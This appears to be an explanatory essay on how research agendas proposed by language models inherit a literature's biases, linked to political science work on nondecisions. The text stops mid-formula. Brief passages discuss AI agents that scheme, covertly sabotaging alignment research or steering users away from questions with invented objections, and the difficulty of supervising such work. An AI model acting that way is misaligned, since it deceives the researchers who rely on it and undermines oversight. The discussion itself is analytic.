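# Mobilization of bias that AI research agendas inherit from training data

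## What an AI-generated research agenda is and how its breadth is measured

A research agenda is the set of questions that a person, group or system chooses to work on, in order of priority. Until recently, only people drew up such agendas. Large language models, which are programs trained on enormous collections of text to predict text, now propose research questions too. Agents built on them (programs that use a model to plan, run code and act on the results) can choose which of those questions to pursue. Much of the models' training material about research comes from published papers, so their proposals may repeat the papers' emphases and omissions. Political scientists use the term mobilization of bias for a similar effect in institutions, where values, rules and routines bring some issues forward and keep others out, whether or not anyone intends it.

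How much of a research agenda a model sets depends on how the researcher and the model divide the work. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (Feng and Liu, 2026) lists who does what at five levels of automation. Humans generate the ideas at four of them, including "vibe researching", in which a researcher gives directions in plain language and agents do most of the labour. The AI generates the ideas only at the fully automatic level. But agents can still influence the ideas in vibe researching, because they also read the literature for the researcher, who is less likely to take up a line of work that their summary skips.

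### From training text to agenda

Developers first train a model to predict the next fragment of text, repeatedly. Nobody chooses research questions at this stage, but the training text already reflects the choices of authors, reviewers and editors about which papers to write and publish. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes publishing as a filter that favours conclusions over process and positive results over negative ones, so a model learns from what gets through. Developers then train the model further, often on human or automated ratings of its answers, in a stage called post-training. If those ratings favour familiar-looking research questions, the model will produce more of them.

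The AI Scientist illustrates the remaining steps. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes this system, which takes a machine-learning project from first idea to finished paper. The user first names a subfield. In one version, the user also supplies code for a simple, well-known experiment, and the first ideas are variations on it. The prompt for this version casts the model as an "ambitious AI PhD student who is looking to publish a paper", so the model is told to aim for publication before it has a research question. The model then writes batches of ideas that vary or extend those already in its archive, and scores each idea from 1 to 10 for interestingness, novelty and feasibility. Next, it searches a database of academic papers and discards any idea too similar to existing work. This filter removes duplicates but still allows many new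 variations on a crowded topic.

A second version starts without the code. Its prompt lists ten example datasets from a public repository, to which people can add others, and each experiment may run for at most an hour. At the end of each stage, a model picks the most promising experiment and drops the rest. When Yamada and colleagues submitted papers to a conference workshop, they also filtered the outputs by hand at every stage, and chose the final three for their working code, correct formatting and fit with the workshop's theme. Those criteria are sensible for testing whether a machine can write an acceptable paper, but none concerns whether the question was the one most worth asking.

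Limits on data and running time favour questions that the data at hand can answer quickly. Researchers call this the streetlight effect, which an ethnographer writing in The New Republic defines as the tendency to study what is easy to study. The name comes from a joke about a drunk who looks for his lost wallet under a streetlight, rather than where he dropped it, because the light is better there. *Insect collecting bias in Arizona with a preliminary checklist of the beetles* analysed the state's collection records and found that closeness to a road was the strongest biasing factor of those it examined, ahead of closeness to cities and airports. The records therefore partly reflect which places collectors could easily reach by road, although some remote mountain ranges were among the most heavily sampled places in the state.

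The effect can lead a field to miss discoveries. Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues (2024), in *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration*, found that diseases with early evidence of a promising genetic target were 16 percentage points less likely to yield breakthroughs than diseases for which the early efforts had failed. Having a decent target apparently kept researchers from looking for a better one. Bisht and colleagues expect AI to strengthen the effect, because its methods need a numerical signal to optimise and so suit problems that researchers already know how to measure.

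Many systems also give the model a selected set of papers to work from. *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compared five methods of selecting eight papers while keeping the instructions fixed. One method ranked papers by similarity to the topic, another ranked them by citations, and the other three used links between papers. Ranking by citations favors papers that the field has already paid attention to. Ideas generated from the same eight papers were 5.6 to 17.9 percent less varied than ideas generated without any papers, depending on the method. But when the researchers pooled ideas from many different sets of eight, four of the five methods, including citation ranking, produced 10.2 to 18.1 percent more variety than using no papers.

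Someone also has to choose the wording of the request. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) gave models the titles and abstracts of related papers, along with an instruction describing the model as a scientist "skilled at synthesizing ideas from existing literature". The models proposed syntheses of existing work far more often than researchers did. Chen and colleagues also tried other prompts and report that this preference did not appear to depend on the wording, even though the original instruction seems to encourage it.

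### Omission without sabotage

None of these steps requires a model to have goals of its own. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers using AI agents for alignment research, which is research on making AI systems behave as intended, and distinguishes two dangers. The first is that an agent may be scheming, meaning that it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective, and may sabotage the research to further it. The second is that an agent with no hidden objective may produce work with systematic errors that nobody notices. Inherited emphasis falls under the second danger.

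Sabotage and inherited emphasis could look alike from outside, since a saboteur might also leave awkward questions off the agenda. But sabotage would concentrate the omissions where an answer would threaten the model's hidden objective. Omissions from inherited emphasis should follow the gaps in the literature and be just as common in fields unrelated to that objective, such as beetle ecology.

Checking results one at a time would not expose an omission of either sort, because a reviewer can only compare a claim with its evidence if both already exist. Bisht and colleagues use the search for solid battery electrolytes as their running example. A system might correctly predict how well thousands of candidate materials conduct ions, but checking those predictions would not raise the question of whether anyone can manufacture or recycle the materials.

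Bowkis and colleagues describe a related failure in evidence about safety. Ten papers may each support the conclusion that an AI system is not scheming, but all rest on the same assumption about how such systems work. A reader who counts them as ten independent pieces of evidence becomes far too confident, even if no paper contains a mistake. Bowkis and colleagues also say that judging whether a body of research is broad enough is part of a task that is hard to supervise, because the task has no clear criteria of success and human judgment of it is systematically flawed. If they are right, even a human reviewer who catches every error at the end of the process is a weak safeguard against a narrow agenda.

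### Reproduction, amplification and convergence

The complaint that a model has inherited a field's bias can mean several things, and evidence for one may be evidence against another.

Reproduction means that a model's proposals cover topics in about the same proportions as the existing literature. If 30 percent of the papers in a field concern one topic, so do about 30 percent of the proposals. Matching shares across many topics would support the claim that a model reproduces the literature, and finding that a model trained on a different literature proposes topics in different proportions would support it more strongly. A marked departure from the literature's shares, in either direction, counts against the claim.

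Amplification means that a model gives common topics or approaches a larger share than the literature does. If this happens, the field's biggest topics gain share while its small ones shrink or vanish. If the biggest topics keep the same share or lose some of it, the claim of amplification is false.

Convergence means that separate runs or separate models produce similar proposals, whether or not these resemble the literature. Testing for it requires only the models' outputs. Evidence supports convergence if ideas from different models are nearly as similar as repeated ideas from one model, and weighs against it if switching models produces as much variety as switching researchers does.

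Reproduction and amplification cannot both occur for the same set of topics. Convergence can occur with either or neither. If every model often proposed a kind of project that researchers seldom attempt, the models would converge without reproducing or amplifying anything in the field. Claims of reproduction and amplification refer to the literature a model was trained on, but experimenters usually compare its proposals with a sample of papers. Chen and colleagues used 11,683 papers from three machine-learning conferences and the journal *Nature Communications*. A model's proposals can differ from such a sample and still match the much larger body of text it was trained on.

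### Measuring breadth

Breadth is a property of a set of ideas. The survey *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (2025) distinguishes it from novelty, which is how far a single idea departs from earlier work. A hundred ideas can each be novel but lack breadth as a set because they all concern much the same question.

One common method turns every idea into an embedding, a long list of numbers that a model computes from a text in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity compares two lists as directions in space and equals 1 when the directions coincide. Subtracting it from 1 gives a distance, *d*, and the average distance over all pairs describes the set. For *n* ideas, *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation* (2026) gives the formula as

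$$D = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} d_{ij}, \qquad d_{ij} = 1 - \cos(\text{idea}_i, \text{idea}_j)$$

Bisht and colleagues used cosine similarity to look for convergence. They gave twelve models from four providers the full text of materials science papers and asked for new hypotheses extending the work. Repeated answers from one model had an average similarity of 0.72, and answers from different providers had an average of 0.64. They also computed the Vendi score, which converts similarities into an effective number of distinct ideas, so that three near-copies count as about one. Ten hypotheses from a single model counted as 2.9 distinct ideas, and ten from ten different models counted as only 3.6. Low scores like these are expected if models converge, but a comparison with ten scientists who had read the same paper would help show how narrow 3.6 is.

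*A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that embeddings can conflate wording with meaning and that similarity values depend on the program that computes them. A similarity of 0.64 therefore means little by itself, and comparing it with a figure from a study that used a different program would be a mistake.

The alternative is to sort ideas into categories and compare the shares. Chen and colleagues sorted each idea by the kind of gap that motivates it and by the kind of method it proposes, with seven categories for each. Two figures then summarise the result. Normalized entropy, from 0 to 1, expresses how evenly one source spreads its ideas over *K* categories, where *p* is the share in each:

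$$H = -\frac{1}{\log_2 K} \sum_{k} p_k \log_2 p_k$$

It is 0 when every idea falls into one category and 1 when all the categories have equal shares. Total variation distance compares two sources, with shares *p* and *q*, and equals the share of one distribution that would have to move for it to match the other:

$$\mathrm{TVD} = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{k} |p_k - q_k|$$

Suppose that researchers and a model spread their ideas over four kinds as follows.

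| Kind of idea | Researchers | Model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 70% | 30 points |
| B | 30% | 20% | 10 points |
| C | 20% | 10% | 10 points |
| D | 10% | 0% | 10 points |

The differences add up to 60 points, and half of that gives a distance of 0.30. The entropy of the researchers' shares is about 1.85, and an even spread over four kinds would have an entropy of 2, so their normalized entropy is about 0.92. The model's entropy is about 1.16, so its normalized entropy is about 0.58.

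Entropy doesn't reflect which kinds are popular. If the researchers' shares were reversed, with 10 percent for A and 40 percent for D, the entropy would still be 0.92, but the distance from the original would be 0.40. Identifying amplification therefore requires looking at the shares themselves. Those in the table are consistent with amplification, because the most popular kind grew from 40 to 70 percent and every other kind shrank. If a second model had the same shares as the first, the distance between them would be zero. That would be only weak evidence of convergence, since two models can fill the same categories with quite different ideas.

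The measured distance between researchers and model also depends heavily on who defines the categories and how. Merging kinds A and B, for example, would reduce it from 0.30 to 0.20 without changing any of the ideas.

These measures cannot show whether a missing idea was worth having, however much they are refined. Kind D vanished from the model's proposals, and the arithmetic is the same whether D was a neglected opportunity or a dead end. A question that appears in neither the researchers' ideas nor the model's has a share of zero in both columns, so it adds nothing to the distance. It probably has no category either, because people tend to derive their categories from existing ideas. Judging an omission requires a comparison standard, which is a record of needs or questions drawn up independently of the agenda. For medical research, the standard might be a ranking of diseases by the harm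 they do, which can be compared with a list of the diseases under study.

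## Mobilization of bias: the concept from political science

In the 1950s and 1960s, political scientists faced the problem of judging an omission while debating who held power in American cities. The sociologist Floyd Hunter had asked well-informed residents of Atlanta to name its most powerful people, and concluded that a small business elite ran the city. The political scientist Robert Dahl thought a reputation for power was poor evidence of it, and preferred to study actual decisions. Baldwin's *The Faces of Power Revisited* describes how Dahl examined three areas of policy in New Haven, Connecticut: urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations. Dahl counted people as influential if they could get their proposals adopted. The influential people differed between areas, so he concluded that no single group ran New Haven.

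Dahl's method could only register issues that somebody had raised. E. E. Schattschneider had already pointed out what such a method would miss in *The Semi-Sovereign People* (1960), his book on American democracy. *E. E. Schattschneider*, a handbook chapter on the book, credits it with developing the concept of agenda-setting and describes the book's subject as partly the competition for space on a crowded political agenda. Schattschneider claimed that organization is itself a mobilization of bias. An organization's members, procedures and purposes make some conflicts easy to pursue and others hard. For instance, a legislature with a committee on farming and none on housing will probably spend more time on farming, even if no legislator has anything against housing.

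### The second face of power

Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz brought this idea into the dispute about cities with *Two Faces of Power* (1962). According to Baldwin, it became the most cited article that the *American Political Science Review* published between 1945 and 2005. Bachrach and Baratz had noticed that sociologists regularly found power concentrated in a few hands, while political scientists found it dispersed. They argued that each camp's assumptions and methods determined its answer in advance. They accepted the political scientists' criticisms of Hunter, but thought that Dahl had seen only one face of power, the kind that people use openly to win decisions. The second face is the power people exercise when they sustain values and procedures that keep an issue out of public discussion. When this works perfectly, researchers have no decision to study.

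Bachrach and Baratz discuss a citizens' commission that advised New Haven's mayor, Richard Lee, on redevelopment. The commission did not veto Lee's proposals, and Dahl took this as a sign that it had almost no power. Bachrach and Baratz replied that it might have been so powerful that Lee proposed nothing it would object to. Wolfinger (1971), in *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics*, defended Dahl and pointed to the scale of Lee's redevelopment programme, which by one measure came to $790.25 per resident in 1966, against an average of $53.51 for all cities. A programme that size suggests that Lee was not timid, although a commission of businessmen might well have wanted redevelopment on that scale. To choose between the two explanations for the lack of a veto, a researcher would need to know what Lee would have proposed without the commission.

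Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, defined the idea more exactly. A nondecision-making situation exists when prevailing values, the rules of the game, power relations among groups or the means of force keep a grievance from becoming an issue that requires a decision. They distinguished this from deciding not to act. A council that votes down a smoke ordinance has made a decision, whereas a nondecision occurs when nobody brings up smoke because everyone knows the council won't discuss it.

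Bachrach and Baratz took their example from Springdale, a rural community that Arthur Vidich and Joseph Bensman had described in a book. Springdale's school administrators had basic grievances but kept them to themselves, because they knew that rural values prevailed in the town, that it settled public business by unanimous vote, and that few of its leaders were professionals. No one else had decided anything about the grievances. Bachrach and Baratz still thought the town's leaders had influenced the outcome, because the leaders sustained the bias, "even if indirectly and unconsciously", and could use their position against anyone who challenged it.

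Wolfinger took a different lesson from the same book. Springdale also had a Community Club, whose members pressed the village board to act. When they gathered enough support for a measure, the board gave in, because its members feared facing opponents at the next election. Anticipating a hostile reaction had silenced the school administrators, but it pushed the board to take up issues it would have preferred to leave alone. The prevailing rules in one town can therefore keep some issues off the agenda and let others onto it, and a researcher has to look at both effects before stating the direction of the bias.

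*Two Faces of Power* also proposed an order of inquiry. Hunter had started by asking who rules, and Dahl by asking whether anyone does. Bachrach and Baratz would have researchers start with the institution's prevailing values, myths and procedures. Researchers would then ask which people or groups, if any, gain from the existing bias and which lose, and next how those who favour existing arrangements keep issues out. Only then would they study actual decisions, as Dahl had, with a better idea of which ones were important. This order lets a researcher identify a bias before knowing whether anyone benefits from it, and identify beneficiaries without assuming that they caused it.

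### Dirty air as a comparison standard

To study issues that never reach the political agenda, a researcher has to show that there was a problem to raise. Matthew Crenson's *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971) did this by comparing cities' air pollution levels with the political attention they gave the problem. Air can be dirty whether or not a city council discusses it, so pollution measurements provided a standard for comparison. If attention had simply followed need, the cities with the dirtiest air would have given pollution the most attention.

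Crenson combined statistics on 51 cities with a comparison of two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana. East Chicago adopted air pollution controls in 1949, and Gary waited until 1962. Gary depended heavily on a single company, U.S. Steel, while East Chicago had several steel producers. Crenson argued that U.S. Steel's reputation for power was enough to delay the issue in Gary, because politicians anticipated the company's objections without its having to raise them. Across the larger group of cities, too, pollution was less likely to become an issue where people thought industry was powerful.

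The comparison makes an absence observable, because one town can be used to estimate what might have happened in the other. But the comparison alone cannot show why the towns differed. Baldwin objects that steelworkers in Gary had an interest in their jobs as well as their health. If stricter controls would have eliminated jobs, some workers may have weighed the two and preferred to accept dirty air. In that case, the silence about pollution in Gary would partly reflect a choice, although perhaps one they should never have had to make.

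Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, admired Crenson's ingenuity but thought that his method reduced the 51 cities to "little more than statistical artifacts". For Debnam, a city's inaction concerns power only if someone can show that it was intentional. Under this demanding condition, Crenson's mismatch between pollution and attention still stands, but as a puzzle to investigate rather than as proof that anyone exercised power.

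A comparison standard also involves a judgment about what deserves attention. These cities had other problems besides dirty air, and a council that neglected pollution to work on poverty might have had its priorities right. Crenson's measurements could show that cities with similar air treated pollution differently, but not how high on the agenda pollution belonged.

### When nobody has a grievance

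Bachrach and Baratz's early account applies only where someone feels a grievance, even if nobody voices it in public. In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), the sociologist Steven Lukes argued that the most effective power prevents people from feeling the grievance at all. He restates the idea in *Nobody to Shoot?* (Hayward and Lukes, 2012), a dialogue with the political scientist Clarissa Hayward. In this third dimension of power, some people influence the desires, beliefs and judgments of others against those others' interests. Researchers can't observe this influence directly, so they have to infer it from a claim about what people would have thought and done without it.

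This covers cases that the earlier account misses, but it requires the researcher to say what people's real interests are when the people themselves disagree. Critics called the idea paternalistic. Baldwin reports that Lukes conceded part of the point in the second edition of 2005, where he accepted that a person's interests are multiple and can conflict, and that power over someone can also be good for them, as a parent's or a teacher's may be.

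Bachrach and Baratz moved some way towards Lukes. In *Power and Its Two Faces Revisited* (1975), their reply to Debnam, they suspected that their conception of interest was too narrow for communities with no apparent dissent, open or hidden. They wrote that their error was perhaps to rely on people's own views of their interests. This bears on research because the people who would benefit from an answer often don't know the question exists. A patient can have an interest in a study of her disease without having heard of the relevant branch of biology.

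### Can anyone study a nondecision?

Wolfinger doubted that the concept of nondecisions was useful for research. He objected that it rests on unrealistic assumptions about political life, that it requires data that are hard or impossible to get, and that even the data researchers can collect do not support sensible conclusions about who has power. He said that no one, including the people who introduced the term, had yet done empirical research explicitly on nondecisions. He thought political scientists could study the useful parts of the concept, such as the effects of different forms of government on policy, without mentioning nondecisions.

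Wolfinger also thought the term "nondecision" had become so broad that it covered almost anything. Bachrach and Baratz's 1970 book *Power and Poverty* defined a nondecision as a decision that suppresses or thwarts a challenge to the decision-maker's values or interests. Wolfinger read this as meaning that decision-makers commit a nondecision every time they win. The book's examples from Baltimore included both conservative appointments to city boards and liberal majorities on city task forces. Even a business association's support for racial integration counted, because it deepened the split between middle-class and militant black residents and so weakened the militants. If both conservative and liberal appointments can be nondecisions, it is hard to see what evidence could show that no nondecision had occurred.

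Bachrach and Baratz had anticipated the complaint about data. In 1963 they agreed that a nondecision is invisible because it is something that did not happen. But they argued that a researcher can observe both a latent issue and the bias, and can therefore study the effect of one on the other. In Springdale, for example, Vidich and Bensman could learn of the administrators' grievances and see the custom of unanimous voting. Crenson's book, published in the same year as Wolfinger's article, provided another answer. Bachrach and Baratz later called it a first-rate comparative study. In his notes, Wolfinger himself cited a suggestion that comparing places might reveal nonevents.

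These answers work best when there is an identifiable grievance and an independent record of it. When a researcher has neither, Wolfinger's objection remains strong, and it is a good reason not to call every narrow agenda a product of power. His complaint about elasticity also applies to research on models. If a researcher would call a model biased in favour of the establishment whether it concentrated on popular topics or avoided them, the charge of bias has no content, so the researcher has to say in advance what an unbiased agenda would look like.

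Debnam's main objection was that the term "nondecision" covers both covert control, in which somebody keeps an issue off the agenda to protect their interests, and a general mobilization of bias that nobody directs. Debnam pointed out that undirected bias need not favour the people in charge, whereas the 1970 definition counts only the suppression of challenges to the decision-maker's values or interests. Covert control always discriminates, since someone is deciding whom to exclude, but a rule or habit can exclude people, even those who uphold it, without any such aim.

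*Decisions and Nondecisions* already contains this mixture. Near the beginning, Bachrach and Baratz describe nondecision-making as a practice of "manipulating" values and institutions so that only safe issues come up, which implies a manipulator. Near the end, they write that the mere existence of a mobilization of bias is enough to stop a latent issue from becoming a question for decision, which requires no manipulator.

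In their 1975 reply, Bachrach and Baratz accused Debnam of contradicting himself, because he held both that the methods used to study decisions could reveal these acts and that the acts were nonevents, which nobody can observe. The charge may be fair, but it does not remove the distinction. They had a better defence in a footnote to *Two Faces of Power*, which describes people who dominate without being conscious of it because no one has seriously challenged their position. The footnote shows that Bachrach and Baratz did not think domination required a plot, though they still assumed that there are dominant people and that they benefit.

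### Bias without intent

Debnam's distinction between nondecisions and the mobilization of bias largely determines whether the concept applies to research agendas drawn up by models. If a nondecision requires somebody to suppress a challenge to their interests, then an agenda that is narrow because of the text a model learned from is not a nondecision. Inherited emphasis is not evidence of such suppression. But a mobilization of bias needs nobody to direct it, so the same agenda may be a clear case of one.

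Political theorists disagree about what counts as *power*. Under Bachrach and Baratz's strict 1963 definition, one party has power over another only when their values conflict and the second complies for fear of a penalty. In their example, a sentry orders a man to halt or be shot. If the man is a soldier who stops because he believes in obeying sentries, the gun is irrelevant and the sentry has exercised no power. Bachrach and Baratz call this authority because the soldier complies with an order that is reasonable by his own values.

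A scientist who takes up a model's list of research questions usually resembles the soldier, because she follows it on the assumption that the model could produce good reasons for its choices. Bachrach and Baratz call authority "false" when that assumption is mistaken, and the term seems to fit a list that reflects little more than how often topics appeared in print. The scientist is free to ignore the list and fears no penalty, but following it narrows her agenda for no good reason.

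In *Nobody to Shoot?*, Lukes ties power to responsibility instead. He argues that people can have power over others through unintended effects or by failing to act, if they could have made a difference. His example is the lack of decent housing for poor and racially oppressed people in older American cities. Landlords who discriminate clearly have power, and so do officials who could remedy the shortage but don't, even if they don't see it as a problem. But where the shortage is the unplanned result of many separate choices by renters, buyers and lenders, Lukes calls it structural and does not call it power. Hayward thinks this leaves out too much. She argues that people who study power should also examine structural constraints that are significant, unequal in their effects and open to remedy.

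On Lukes's view, the people around the model can hold power, but the model itself cannot. No single author is responsible for the balance of topics in millions of papers. But a developer decides what the ratings in post-training reward, and the designer of a research system decides which datasets it lists. If they could widen the agenda with modest effort and don't, Lukes would have grounds to hold them responsible, even if they had never noticed it was narrow. On Hayward's view, the inherited balance of topics could be criticized too. The disagreement matters most for remedies, because structural narrowness may persist however careful each developer is.

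### Transferring the concept to research

Most parts of the concept have counterparts in research. The prevailing values include the preference for positive results over negative ones. The rules of the game include reviewers' standards and, in an automated system, the time limit on experiments or the search that discards ideas close to existing papers. Power relations among groups also have a counterpart, since funders and data owners can make some projects possible and others not.

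The idea of anticipated reactions may carry over best to AI research. A scientist who expects reviewers to reject a study may never write it up, much as Springdale's school administrators never aired their grievances. The published literature then contains no trace of the study or of the decision to drop it. A model trained on this literature could repeat the omission without anticipating anyone's reaction, because its training data never included the alternative. The scientist's motive may have been sensible at the time, but the omission would continue without it.

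Several groups plausibly gain from the bias. Researchers who already work on popular topics gain citations when a model proposes more work on those topics. The owners of a widely used dataset gain when systems build experiments around it, and a company gains if nobody studies the harm its product does. The user may also gain, at least in the short run, if she wants a publishable paper and familiar questions are easier to publish. All of them can gain without having influenced the model, so a researcher following Bachrach and Baratz's order of inquiry can identify them as beneficiaries and leave open whether they helped cause the bias.

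Debnam noticed that undirected bias can also hurt those who share it. For example, the disease researchers whom Hoelzemann and colleagues studied gained nothing by missing breakthroughs. An account of power in which someone benefits from every neglected question would be wrong about this case.

The analogy fails in some places. A model has no evident stake in the outcome, whereas U.S. Steel stood to lose money from pollution controls, and Gary's politicians could foresee its opposition. A model that proposes a hundred variations on a popular experiment loses nothing if a scientist asks for something else, and will usually provide it. Bachrach and Baratz also expected that when a submerged issue surfaced, people would consciously use the existing bias against those who raised it. A model need not respond this way when a user asks about a neglected topic. If it did resist, by steering the conversation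 back or inventing objections, that would be a reason to suspect covert control or a hidden objective rather than emphasis inherited from training data.

An unasked question may also have no group pressing it. Political issues come from grievances, and Gary's residents breathed the smoke whether or not their council discussed it. Some research questions are similar, because the lack of an answer harms people who are ill, poor or exposed to a hazard. But no one has a grievance about a problem in pure mathematics that nobody has formulated, and it is doubtful that anyone's interests are at stake in a way that Lukes could identify. That problem might still have been the most fruitful question in its field. Mobilization of bias is of little use for analyzing this loss, because the concept was designed for conflicts between groups.

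The encyclopedia entry *Nondecision-Making* notes that an issue can miss the agenda because it threatens someone or because many issues compete for limited space. A city council can discuss only so much at a meeting, and limited space probably accounts for most omissions from its agenda. A model can easily write another thousand proposals, so limited space doesn't explain a narrow set of ideas well. It is a more plausible reason for a narrow set of experiments, since these use computing time and human attention. A researcher who finds a topic missing should therefore check whether it was never proposed or was proposed but not selected for an experiment.

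Models can provide evidence that is hard to get from a city. Wolfinger complained that the necessary data were unobtainable, and in New Haven they largely were, because nobody could rerun the mayor's career without the commission. Experimenters can run a model a thousand times with the same instructions, then change one rule and run it another thousand. They can also keep every idea that a filter discards, which would be like having minutes of every conversation in which Springdale's administrators decided to keep quiet. The logs do not contain ideas that the model never produced, so researchers still need an outside standard of comparison for those.

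### Undone science

Sociologists of science have applied similar reasoning to human research agendas. "Undone Science", a 2010 article by Scott Frickel, David Hess and colleagues, uses the term for research that is unfunded, unfinished or generally ignored, but that social movements or other civil society organizations often identify as worth doing. The article treats such gaps as part of a wider struggle in which groups with unequal resources compete to shape research agendas. On this account, a missing study can be a systematic product of relations between governments, industry and social movements, just as Crenson saw a missing smoke ordinance as a systematic product of such relations.

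Undark's *Undone Science*, an article about research and polluted communities, gives an example of the kind of constituency the term concerns. It describes Avalon, a community near the Shenango Coke Works in Pennsylvania, where smells like burning rubber were sometimes strong enough to wake residents at night. People in that position don't need scientific training to know what they want studied. They can ask what is in the air and what it does to them, and notice when no one has an answer.

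This helps with two of the difficulties in applying mobilization of bias to research. It identifies a group that presses the question, and the group's requests provide a standard of comparison independent of the literature. For example, an experimenter could collect research requests from patients' organizations or residents near industrial sites and count how many appear among a model's proposals on the same subject. Topics that the groups raise often and the model almost never raises would be candidates for undone science that the model also neglects.

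However, this standard favors groups with money and experience, because they find it easier to publish their requests. Poorly organized people may therefore be missing from the record as well as from the literature. Groups can also misjudge what research could achieve, or repeat a question that scientists answered long ago. And the emphasis on civil society excludes questions that nobody has thought to ask. The case that a topic is neglected is much stronger when more than one standard supports it, such as a group's requests together with a measurement of harm.

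The concept of undone science helps to establish that a question is missing and that people want it answered. It does not identify the cause, so it does not imply that a model inherited the gap. A model could ignore the residents of Avalon because few papers discuss coke works, because it was instructed to favour experiments that can run on a computer, or because the user asked for something else.

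### What would justify the term

Before calling an omission mobilization of bias, a researcher should be able to show that the question was a real candidate for the agenda. Suppose a model writes 1,000 proposals for research on infectious diseases, and only five (0.5 percent) concern a parasite that causes 6 percent of the total harm from such diseases, according to an independent ranking. Even a gap that large could be reasonable. Doctors may already have a cheap cure, so that the remaining problem is delivering it, or the obvious studies may be impossible with present methods. The researcher has to rule out such explanations first, because leaving out a settled or hopeless question is good judgment.

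The researcher then needs to find the value, rule or routine that keeps the question out. With a model, the researcher can often do this by experiment. If the instructions restrict projects to public datasets, and removing only that restriction raises the parasite's share from 0.5 to 4 percent, then the restriction accounts for most of the gap. If the share hardly changes, the cause lies elsewhere, perhaps in the training. To attribute the bias to the training data specifically, the researcher would also have to connect the omission to the literature the model learned from, since post-training could produce the same omission.

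One neglected disease is not enough to show a bias, because any finite agenda leaves something out. The researcher should look for a pattern across many omissions, preferably one they predicted beforehand. If the model neglects diseases of poor countries in general, including those with plenty of public data, its agenda favours some people's needs over others'. If the neglected diseases have nothing in common, and a second set of 1,000 proposals neglects different ones, chance is a better explanation.

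Evidence about who gains and who loses belongs at this stage, and it doesn't have to show who is responsible. Patients with the neglected diseases lose, and people whose diseases receive the extra attention benefit, whether or not anyone planned it. To allege covert control, the researcher would also need evidence, such as a record of a developer removing the question from the system's proposals, that somebody knew it was missing and kept it out to protect an interest. To assign responsibility in Lukes's sense, it would be enough to show that an identifiable person or organization could have corrected the omission and did not.

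## How training can carry a literature's emphases into a model's proposals

If a model's research proposals cluster around a few topics, the cause could be the text it learned from, the way developers trained it afterwards, or the settings and search tools of the system around it. The cause matters because a user can change a setting in a minute, whereas retraining a large model on different text takes a developer with a great deal of money.

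### Frequency in the training text

A model learns to predict tokens, which are words or parts of words. Suppose that topic A follows the words "The main open problem in this field is" in 60 percent of the training texts, topic B in 30 percent and topic C in 10 percent. At each prediction, training penalizes the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that followed. The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities are exactly 60, 30 and 10 percent, so the topics' frequency alone should lead the model to reproduce those proportions. A model that gave A 100 percent would have no penalty on the texts that name A but an unlimited one on the rest.

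Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, write that next-token prediction favours likely continuations and smooths over outliers. That is true of a system that always picks the most likely continuation, but training penalizes a model least when it gives rare continuations the same probability they have in the training text. Real models fall short of this ideal and may learn a topic badly when it has only a handful of papers. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, distinguishes between omissions in the training text and a model's loss of some of the variety that the text did contain.

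Some evidence suggests that a model's outputs reflect how often things appear in its training text. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) counted how often each US state is named in RedPajama, a public collection of training text. The researchers then asked Claude 4 Sonnet to name states and give a probability for each. Averaged over ten trials, the model's probabilities came close to the shares in the corpus, with a divergence of 0.12 on a measure where 0 is a perfect match. RedPajama is only a stand-in for the text that Claude's developer used, and naming a state is much simpler than proposing a study.

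A topic's share of the training text can also differ from its share of papers. A popular topic also appears in textbooks, news stories and other papers' introductions, so a topic with 60 percent of the papers might have 75 percent of the text. A model that matched the text would then seem to amplify the topic if an experimenter compared its proposals with a sample of papers. Because journals favour positive results, a model that followed the frequencies in its training text would also rarely propose null hypotheses. Frequency does less to explain why the models that Chen and colleagues tested combined existing work more often than researchers did.

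The cleanest test would be to train two models that differ only in their training text. If one corpus contained every text about topic C twice, C's share of the corpus would rise from 10 to about 18 percent. C's share of that model's proposals should rise by about as much if frequency explains them. If the proposals hardly changed, frequency would be a poor explanation.

### Sampling that favours likely answers

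A model computes a probability for every possible next token, and a program then picks one. The temperature setting controls how strongly the program favours likely tokens. At temperature *T*, the program raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to one. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, while a temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities, so that 60, 30 and 10 percent become about 78, 20 and 2 percent after rescaling. Another common setting, top-p, keeps only as many of the most likely tokens as are needed for their probabilities to reach a threshold. With the original probabilities and a threshold of 90 percent, the program would keep the first two tokens and never pick the third.

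These settings should amplify a literature's emphases, but they act on topics less directly than the arithmetic implies, because they work one token at a time and a proposal's first words ("We propose to investigate whether") often don't commit it to a topic. An experimenter can easily isolate the effect by changing only the setting and keeping the model and the request fixed.

Zhang and colleagues ran this test on poems, with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash at six temperatures from 0.4 to 1.4. At every temperature, asking for a single poem gave a worse combination of variety and quality than asking for several poems with their probabilities. Raising the temperature should have closed this gap if a low temperature were the only problem. Rios-Sialer similarly reads earlier work as evidence that higher temperatures add incoherence faster than novelty. Sampling settings can narrow a model's output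 further, but much of the narrowness seems to be already present in the model's probabilities.

### Raters who prefer the familiar

Zhang and colleagues argue that the people whose ratings guide post-training like familiar text for reasons unrelated to its merit. People tend to prefer things they have seen before, for example, and to find easily read statements more believable. Zhang and colleagues use the original model's own probabilities to measure familiarity, since that model learned what typical text looks like. If *x* is a request and *y* an answer, they treat the rating *R* as a sum:

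$$R(x,y) = M(x,y) + \alpha \log P_0(y \mid x) + \varepsilon_x$$

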